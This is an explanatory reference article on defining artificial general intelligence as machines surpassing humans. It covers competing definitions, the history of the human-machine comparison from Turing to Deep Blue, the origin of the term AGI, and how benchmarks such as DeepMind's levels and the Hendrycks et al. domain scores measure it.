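# Defining AGI as the point where machines surpass humans, and the critics of that definition

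## What does it mean for AGI to surpass humans?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do a very wide range of tasks. Most people who define it more precisely say that AGI arrives when machines match or outperform people across most of what people can do. No definition is generally accepted, although companies raise money to build AGI and governments write policy about it.

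OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave one of the most widely quoted definitions of AGI in its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A news report, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), summarized this as making machines smarter than people. OpenAI's *About* page later used nearly the same words, explaining AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The charter and the *About* page are not equivalent, because outperforming people at paid work is a matter of results, and a very intelligent person can still do a job badly.

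Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The phrase opens Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), a radio interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a more modest standard, under which a machine must at least equal the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

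A machine could meet one of these standards and fail another. One that did most paid work better than people but couldn't form new memories after training would arguably meet OpenAI's definition. It would fail the test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because they assess long-term memory separately. A machine with the general cognitive abilities of an educated adult but no specialized job skills would pass that test and fall short of OpenAI's definition.

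### Four choices inside every definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. When comparing humans with machines, it helps to specify the threshold too, and to focus on the condition that causes the most trouble, which is how much the machine must do unaided.

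Suppose a system drafts contracts better than most lawyers but cannot run a client meeting. Nobody would call it AGI, since it does only one kind of task. But even whether it surpasses lawyers has no single answer, for reasons that also apply to whether a machine surpasses humans.

Whether a machine surpasses humans depends partly on which humans it is compared with. A system that drafts contracts could easily beat adults in general, because most have never drafted one. The same system could beat practising lawyers more often than not and still lose to a partner who has spent thirty years on shipping contracts. Researchers call the people in such a comparison the human baseline. The term also covers the conditions they work under. A lawyer with a free afternoon and the firm's old contracts is harder to beat than the same lawyer with twenty minutes and nothing to work from.

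Hassabis and Hendrycks differ largely in the human baseline they use. In a January 2026 interview with Kantrowitz at Davos, *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, Hassabis said AGI should have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", and gave Einstein, Picasso and Mozart as examples. His reason, given in Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, is that the human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, so nobody can be sure a system is fully general until it matches everything brains are known to have done. No single person meets that baseline, as the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen objects in an article by Johnson for the University of California. Chen thinks people who demand universal mastery have confused general intelligence with something higher.

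Whether the client meeting matters depends on the list of tasks. The system passes if the list includes only drafting, but fails if it covers the lawyer's whole job, because a lawyer who cannot talk to clients will soon have no contracts to draft. One way to specify the list is with a benchmark, a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Our system would do very well on a benchmark of two hundred drafting assignments, but the score would not measure how it handles client meetings.

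"Most economically valuable work" is much harder to turn into a list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), notes that the phrase leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. One could count tasks, hours or wages. Contract drafting, for example, takes up few of the world's working hours but pays well, so its weight would depend on the measure. Hendrycks and colleagues would hardly count it, since they test abilities that educated people commonly have rather than specialised know-how.

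The word "cognitive" also shortens the list. Mitchell told Science Friday that it excludes physical work, so ChatGPT's inability to fix the plumbing doesn't count against it. A client meeting is harder to classify, because it is nearly all talk and judgement when held by video but requires a body when held in an office. Hassabis himself has not kept to cognitive work, since at Davos he added physical intelligence to his requirements, with elite athletes as the model.

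The result also depends on the threshold. Our system matches the ordinary lawyer and beats most lawyers but not all of them, so it Passes "match" and "outperform most" but fails "outperform all". Changing the baseline can have the same effect as changing the threshold. Beating nine lawyers in ten is roughly the same as matching the lawyer who is better than nine in ten, so a definition is incomplete unless it specifies both. The charter's phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans or how many of them.

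Superintelligence, the top of the scale, is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Kantrowitz suggested to Hassabis that a machine able to do everything on Hassabis's list would already be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed because individual people have done those things, and he reserved the term for feats beyond any human brain, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions. His answer works for each item separately but less well for the whole list, since nobody has had both Einstein's ability in physics and Mozart's in music.

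The remaining choice is how much help the machine may have. Our system writes a fine draft once a lawyer has met the client and noted what the parties agreed. Without that help, it would write a polished contract with terms the parties had never agreed to. OpenAI's definition rules out such help by requiring AGI to be "highly autonomous". Katja Grace and colleagues also ruled it out in a 2023 survey, summarised by Aguilera Briones, when they asked AI researchers when "unaided machines" would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

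Automation means using a machine to do a task in place of a person, and augmentation means using a machine to let a person do more, or do something new. The firm automates if it replaces its junior drafters with the software, and augments if its lawyers use the software to take on clients who could not previously afford them. The software is the same in both cases, but testing what it can do alone shows little about how well it would augment the lawyers' work.

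The table below shows how five wordings settle the four choices. Sarma and colleagues take the standard in the last row from recent forecasting work, where it is called "top human-expert dominating AI".

| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | Threshold | Unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | "Humans", no group named | Most economically valuable work | Outperform | Yes, "highly autonomous" |
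| Hassabis, speaking to Kantrowitz | Humanity at its best | All cognitive capabilities, plus physical skill | Match | Not specified |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten areas of cognition, no physical skills | Match or exceed | Not in the wording |
| Grace and colleagues, survey question | Human workers | Every task | Better and more cheaply | Yes |
| Top-expert standard, in Sarma and colleagues | The best professionals | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Match or exceed | Not in the wording |

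Differences like these can change whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under several families of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on performance but failed under definitions based on psychological test profiles or on how efficiently a system learns. Under an economic definition, the result was undecided for lack of evidence that machines were replacing labour. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is better evidence that the answer can depend on the definition than of how often it does.

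### Generality and level

Generality is the range of a system's abilities, and level is how good it is at each of them. A pocket calculator has a high level but almost no generality, because it is far better at arithmetic than any person alive and can do nothing else. A ten-year-old child is not outstanding at much but is far more general, able to read a story, find the way home, notice that a friend is upset and learn a card game.

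AGI needs both generality and a high level of performance, and several researchers separate the two in their definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues call them "versatility" and "proficiency". A Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris grades how well a system performs separately from whether it is narrow or general, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. The phrase "smarter than humans" blurs the two because it suggests a single scale with humans at some point on it. Deep Blue, the chess computer, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, were both better than the best humans at their games, but as Mitchell pointed out on Science Friday, they could do nothing else.

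Average scores can also be confusing. A system that excels at half its tasks and does very badly at the other half can have the same mean score as one that is ordinary at all of them, but an employer would find them very different to work with. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each of their ten areas contribute at most a tenth of the total, so exceptional mathematical ability cannot make up for a lack of memory.

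Definitions also differ on what should count as width. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them partly by whether a machine must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn them. At the law firm, a junior lawyer who has never seen a film-financing contract can learn the basics in a few weeks. The drafting system may know forty kinds of contract to the junior's five, but be unable to learn another until its makers retrain it. The system is more general if present skills are what count, while the junior is more general if the ability to learn is. Hassabis favors the learning definition, and told Kantrowitz that "when we say general, we mean general learning".

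### Measurement, forecast and goal

People use the comparison with humans in three ways, and a sentence about machines outperforming humans can shift from one to another without anyone noticing.

When used as a measurement, the comparison describes what a system can do now. Hendrycks and colleagues use it this way. They turn their definition into a score from 0 to 100 per cent and warn that the score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. A measurement should give the same result when different people carry it out.

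Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the "full automation of labor." Sarma and colleagues suggest distinguishing when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may then both be right. The contract drafter would also have three dates: when a version first works, when most firms have adopted it, and when lawyers' incomes start to change.

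OpenAI's charter uses the comparison with humans as a goal, defining AGI within a statement of the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A company can pursue such a mission without a precise threshold, and Altman's *Our principles* (2026) restates the mission without repeating the charter's definition. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), which quotes the remark, connects the trigger with OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. A contract that depends on AGI needs a measurement, because someone has to be able to establish whether AGI has been reached. An announcement that AGI is here needs one too, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims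 of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia specified a definition or a test when they made theirs.

A goal also has to be worth reaching, and no measurement or forecast can show that it is. The law firm could know exactly how its system compares with lawyers, and correctly predict when every rival will have a similar system, but still not have decided whether it wants fewer lawyers or better-served clients.

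Critics have objected to the comparison in all three uses. Some argue that "human level" is not a coherent standard, including Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that human intelligence is general. Others object that aiming to outperform people at paid work sets machines against workers. A relational critique is that scoring machines and people as separate performers leaves out the relationships in which intelligence develops and has its value. Some researchers consider AGI a poor goal for their field, partly because, as *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues, its definitions present choices about values as technical ones.

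## Where did the contest between humans and machines come from?

The comparison between machines and people is nearly fifty years older than the term AGI. In 1950 a "computer" could still be a person who did calculations for a living. That year, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the British mathematician Alan Turing, described the new digital computers as machines meant to carry out any operation that such a person could. The paper also made a much more famous comparison, a guessing game in which a machine tries to pass for a human.

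### The imitation game and the Dartmouth proposal

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a question about a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

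In Turing's game, the machine must fool the judge as often as a man does when he pretends to be a woman. Later in the paper, Turing has a man play the woman's part. This is closer to what people now call the Turing test, in which a judge must decide which of two hidden correspondents is human.

Players in Turing's imitation game communicate by typing, so their physical traits don't count. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questions can cover almost any other subject. In his sample questions, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and takes half a minute to add two five-digit numbers, getting the answer wrong by a hundred. A machine that added instantly and correctly would give itself away. Doing well at the game is therefore different from outperforming people,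 because a machine may have to hide what it does better.

Turing claimed less for the game than many later writers did. He considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called this objection "a very strong one". His only reply was that it would not matter if a machine could play the game well. On this view, a machine that fails may still think. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Turing offered that figure as a forecast, though people often treat it as a pass mark, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, remembered the paper as more propaganda than philosophy,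 meant to persuade people to take intelligent machines seriously. Turing read passages aloud to Gandy with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

Turing does mention a contest on the last page of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", where he hopes that machines will eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He was unsure whether to start with chess or to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child, and he thought researchers should try both. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has since traced an excessive focus on human-like AI, at workers' expense, to Turing's game, but the game itself does not reward a machine for being better than a person.

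Artificial intelligence got its name five years later, when four American researchers asked for money to bring together ten people for two months in the summer of 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The researchers wanted to find out how a machine could use language, work with abstract ideas, improve itself and "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". They would have counted the summer a success if it brought a significant advance on one or more of these problems, and they set no human score for a machine to beat.

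A problem "now reserved for humans", as the Dartmouth proposal put it, stops being reserved for them as soon as a machine solves it, so a field that defines its work this way can never point to a solved problem as an example of that work. The name "artificial intelligence" also invited comparison with humans. Some of those at Dartmouth preferred "complex information processing", as Mitchell told Scientific American, and nobody would have thought to ask whether a machine had reached human level at that.

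### Computers as partners

Other researchers in the same years wanted computers to work in partnership with people. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took his model from the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the tree's fruit, and neither species can live without the other. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work needed to prepare for a decision.

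He thought this would help because he had tracked his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, then saw the relationship at once. When he compared six experiments that had measured the same thing in different ways, he calculated for several hours and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. Worse, he had been choosing problems partly by how much clerical work they required. He had studied only himself, and he said he hoped he was not typical, but he had identified clerical work that computers could do without being intelligent.

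Licklider would have judged success by whether the human-computer partnership did intellectual work much more effectively than "man alone". In 1960 nobody needed to compare the partnership with the computer alone, because no computer could do much of that work by itself. Once a computer can, a partnership may do better than the person alone but worse than the computer alone, as later happened with human-computer chess teams.

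Licklider was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. He noted that a program for proving geometry theorems already worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. In the meantime, he argued for a partnership between people and computers. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not solve military problems on their own until 1980, which Licklider reckoned would leave five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He disliked the half-automated systems of his day, in which the remaining operators did whatever engineers had failed to automate and helped the machine more than it helped them.

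In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) wanted to increase a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. His plan did not depend on whether humans or machines would come out ahead, and he made no concession on that question. He imagined an architect working at a screen with a computer he called the "clerk". The architect decides what to build and sketches it on a hillside, while the clerk redraws the building from any angle and keeps the specifications. The clerk also works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

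Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person with tools, language and methods of working. A faster computer would help very little if nobody had learned to use it well. Success meant quicker or better understanding, better solutions, and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. He proposed to start with computer programmers, partly because their effectiveness is easier to compare than that of most people who solve complex problems, and partly because a program can be judged by the question "Does it actually work?" His report's estimate that three people using the system together might be ten times as effective as three without it comes from a character in a fictional demonstration, and Engelbart had yet to run the experiments.

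Engelbart's programme produced the computer mouse and a public demonstration of interactive computing that admirers call the "Mother of All Demos". Most of his awards were for these, as the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* points out, although his main concern was what people could do with the technology. Hundreds of millions of people later used computers much as he and Licklider had hoped. But when a computer helps an architect design a better building, nobody has been defeated, and the achievement is hard to mark with a public event.

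### Beating the champion

Chess was well suited to a contest between humans and machines. A match has agreed rules and a result, and the world champion provides a human standard to beat without anyone having to define intelligence. A match is also far simpler to arrange than a trial of machines in ordinary jobs, which the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005. IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's history of its chess machine, describes the game as long considered "an ideal test" of whether a computer could rival the human brain. An IBM engineer had written the first complete chess program in 1957. In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for a computer that could beat the world's best human player. Mental Floss' *A Brief History of Deep Blue, IBM's Chess Computer* records that the prize went unclaimed for 17 years.

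In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. No computer had won a match of that length against a reigning champion before. Kasparov accused IBM of cheating, but the machine was the product of long, gradual engineering, as IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov* recounts. Millions of people followed the match, and the podcast The Last Invention's *Playing the Wrong Game* still introduces it like a boxing bout, with Kasparov at 176 pounds in one corner and a 1.4-ton supercomputer in the other.

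Companies kept testing their machines against human champions after Deep Blue. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the company then began building a machine to compete against expert debaters. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of Go, a more complex game than chess. IoT World Today's *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) presents these wins as one line of progress from Deep Blue, although the methods had changed. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while AlphaGo relied on neural networks, programs that adjust themselves by learning from examples. Someone who followed only the matches could easily have taken the wins as signs that a single ability was improving.

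Each time a machine won a game, people thought less of that game as a test of intelligence. Chess had been treated as a measure of thinking, but it mattered much less in arguments about intelligence after Kasparov lost, as Béchard describes in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real" intelligence to keep it exclusive to humans, reclassifying whatever machines can now do as merely mechanical. The Turing test lost standing too, and when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed one in 2025, the result barely made the news. Turing had instead expected that by the year 2000 one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

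Hofstadter's explanation fits some critics better than others. Chess looked like a sign of intelligence because people need foresight and judgement to play it well, and a person who can plan ten moves ahead can usually do many other things. Deep Blue could beat the champion but do nothing else. Someone who had insisted in 1990 that only a real thinker could beat Kasparov had to account for Deep Blue's win in 1997, but everyone else could reasonably conclude that chess had been a poor test.

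The standard has also become easier for machines to meet. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. A later test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots made slow progress on such tasks, and definitions of AGI gradually dropped the physical world, Mitchell told Scientific American. They narrowed first to cognitive tasks and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Turing had left bodies out on principle, but this later change removed tasks that machines were struggling with.

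### How AGI got its name

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), from the year of Deep Blue's victory. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, warned that self-replicating machines or fully automated arms production could set off an unstable arms race. He defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace human brains in work such as running a mine or planning a battle.

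Gubrud thought the danger was that machines would replace people. He argued that people had limited the pace of the arms race during the Cold War because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A military machine that ran itself would not have these limits. He also thought AI was unlikely to stop at human level. Even a machine that only reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass people at once, since it would need no rest and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling. In practice, he expected AI to develop in unfamiliar forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

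Hardly anyone noticed the term, and a second group came up with it independently. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities and could not find a title. They had been calling the book "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people because narrow AI is real AI too, as he said in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but had nothing better.

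The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using. *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (Goertzel, 2011) gives two reasons for rejecting it. The term implied that everyone else's systems were weak, which seemed rude to the makers of Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel also saw a drawback, writing that no real system will ever be totally general because each will be better at some kinds of problem than others. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after choosing the title.

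Goertzel and his colleagues adopted the term partly in reaction to the matches. Mitchell told Scientific American that the group saw the field narrowing to single tasks such as chess, and used the term AGI to call it back to its original aim of broadly capable machines. That aim was out of fashion in the 1990s, when people who talked about building thinking machines were taken for nutcases, according to Goertzel, quoted in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026). Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time and is now a professor of ethics and technology, took the new term as an insult to everyone working on narrower problems, many of which later helped advance the field.

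This group aimed for generality and expected machines to pass human level along the way. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser, because, he said, there is no reason to think humans are the most intelligent things possible. His objection rules out human level as the final goal but still allows it as a reference point, which is how he had used it when he described the book as covering broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond".

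The term reached the companies partly through Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. In August 2010, Hassabis told a conference by San Francisco Bay that he would discuss approaches to building AGI, and hesitated before saying the word, according to a profile carried by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers. In 2018, OpenAI put AGI in its charter. The charter's definition kept the breadth of the older idea by covering "most economically valuable work", but added the requirement that machines "outperform" people across that breadth. Goertzel would have considered a system with wide but mediocre abilities a step towards general intelligence, and perhaps a modest example of it, but such a system does not meet the charter's definition.

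Other definitions have gone further in the same direction. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviews several of them in *AGI* and then adopts its own, which requires AGI to do the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert's level, including projects that last months. Google DeepMind's scale, which Legg helped to write in 2023, departed from this trend by grading generality separately from performance. On that scale, ChatGPT already counted as "Emerging AGI", roughly equal to an unskilled person at a wide range of tasks.

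Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean what he would call superintelligence. He dates AGI to the first large language models, which were barely articulate but would attempt almost any task described in words. That date is defensible if AGI means generality, but it would be very strange if AGI meant outperforming experts. Companies probably had a commercial reason to prefer the more demanding definition, because a machine that does many jobs badly is hard to sell.

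The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave the definition legal consequences. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 to help build AGI. Under terms the companies revised in October 2025, it kept the right to be first to use OpenAI's technology in products until OpenAI announced that AGI had arrived. A panel of experts would then have to verify the announcement. Scientific American asked how the panel would decide that machines had reached human level. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's president, the term no longer had any contractual effect.

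## How is "better than humans" measured?

The expert panel in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have had to choose its own test. In September 2026, the AGI Society wrote that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and listed proposals, starting with Turing's imitation game. Newer methods rank a machine against skilled people, score it on the mental abilities that psychologists test, or compare its work with a professional's. These methods can give different results for the same machine, largely because they combine its strengths and weaknesses differently.

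### Google DeepMind's levels

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale. The scale is a grid whose rows are levels of performance. One column is for narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and the other is for general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The table below gives some of the paper's examples, with general systems as they stood in 2023.

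| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
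| 4, Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

A system at the 90th percentile does a task better than 90% of the people it is compared with. From level 2 upwards, those people are adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would include only adults who are literate and fluent in English. The human baseline therefore changes with the task. Hundreds of millions of people can write a short essay in English, many of them badly, but nearly everyone who can draft a shipping contract has trained to do it, so reaching the 90th percentile is much harder for contracts than for essays.

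Morris and colleagues do not always follow this rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. It might have had a lower rating if they had compared it only with people who can draw.

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most tasks, and it may do better or worse on the others. In September 2023, the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they counted overall as Emerging AGI. The paper suggests that Competent AGI best matches many earlier definitions, and places the standard in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Exceptional.

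A system's level describes what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A separate scale covers autonomy, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works by itself. A company could build an Expert system and use it only as a consultant.

The grid lacks a list of tasks and a definition of "most". Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, since people have gaps too and are still generally intelligent. They propose a benchmark that testers would keep adding tasks to. A tester could show that a system has not reached a level just by finding things that people can typically do and the system cannot. Showing that it has reached a level is harder, and testers would have to agree that any remaining failures were too unusual to matter. Until such a benchmark exists, a general rating is an informed judgement, and they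 call their own placements approximate.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers a scale with five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the DeepMind grid treats generality as all or nothing. The objection is a good one, because a system that could do every kind of legal work but nothing else would fall in the same narrow column as a chess program. Aguilera Briones objects that no set procedure governs changes to the grid's levels or the choice of benchmarks. Those decisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the grid, which also builds systems that the grid would rate.

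In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind team, again including Morris and Legg, proposes a way to collect the missing measurements. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. People and machines would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools. Each system would then get a percentile for each faculty instead of a single level.

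This proposal also uses a different human baseline, a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, so systems are no longer compared with specialists on specialist tasks. It is stricter about weaknesses, because scoring below the median in even one faculty counts as a significant weakness. The paper profiles only invented systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing tests inadequate, partly because many are public and a model may have been trained on the answers.

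### Ten domains of human cognition

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving many different tests to large numbers of people and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

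One standard version has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They made ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 per cent, and a system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI. The table gives one sample task from each domain, with the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

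| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
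| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as quickly as possible | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

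GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. Neither model could store new long-term memories, so both would have to relearn a user's preferences in each new conversation.

The choice of domains affects the total. The standard list of 16 treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If they had counted one, with nine domains of equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored about 61 per cent with the same abilities. The total also depends on the weights within the domains, where planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

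*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets excellent performance in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. Each domain counts for at most ten per cent, so a system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory storage at all. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves, compare the result to amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, would instead be zero for any system that scores zero in one domain, as GPT-5 does.

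The "well-educated adult" in the definition is more accomplished than the phrase suggests. The sample questions ask about the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto, a way of posing the body, in ancient sculpture. Many graduates would miss one or both. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 per cent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree alone would not be enough. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is therefore measured against that standard, not against an ordinary graduate's ability. Burnell and colleagues object that this and other earlier tests of its kind lack robust comparisons with people.

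A high score may also reflect preparation more than ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts an argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data even if the system cannot reason about anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword questions and try similar ones, because companies sometimes train models on material close to the test. This helps against memorised answers, but a model trained on thousands of similar problems will still have an advantage.

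The two groups also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long inputs as workarounds that hide weak memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with whatever tools are built into it, although they admit this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. A model that keeps good notes could do well on memory under Burnell's approach and badly under Hendrycks's.

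In August 2026, the official website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, though GPT-5 was several models out of date by then. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 per cent. Anyone can grade a newer model using the published tasks, but two graders might reach different totals because some tasks leave room for judgement.

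### Tests of paid work

Nilsson's employment test, proposed in 2005, replaces the list of mental abilities with a list of jobs. He wrote that systems with true human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid" (quoted in Goldfeder et al.). Progress would be the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably, and an employer can judge whether a job has been done well without a theory of intelligence.

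Goldfeder and colleagues object that a standard based on work, like the one in OpenAI's charter, would require testing on an ever-growing set of tasks. The list of jobs can also shrink as machines succeed at them. Hardly anyone now earns a living as a human computer of the kind Turing described in 1950, so a list of today's jobs would leave out one of machines' clearest successes. A tester would therefore have to choose a date for the list. Morris and colleagues add that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value.

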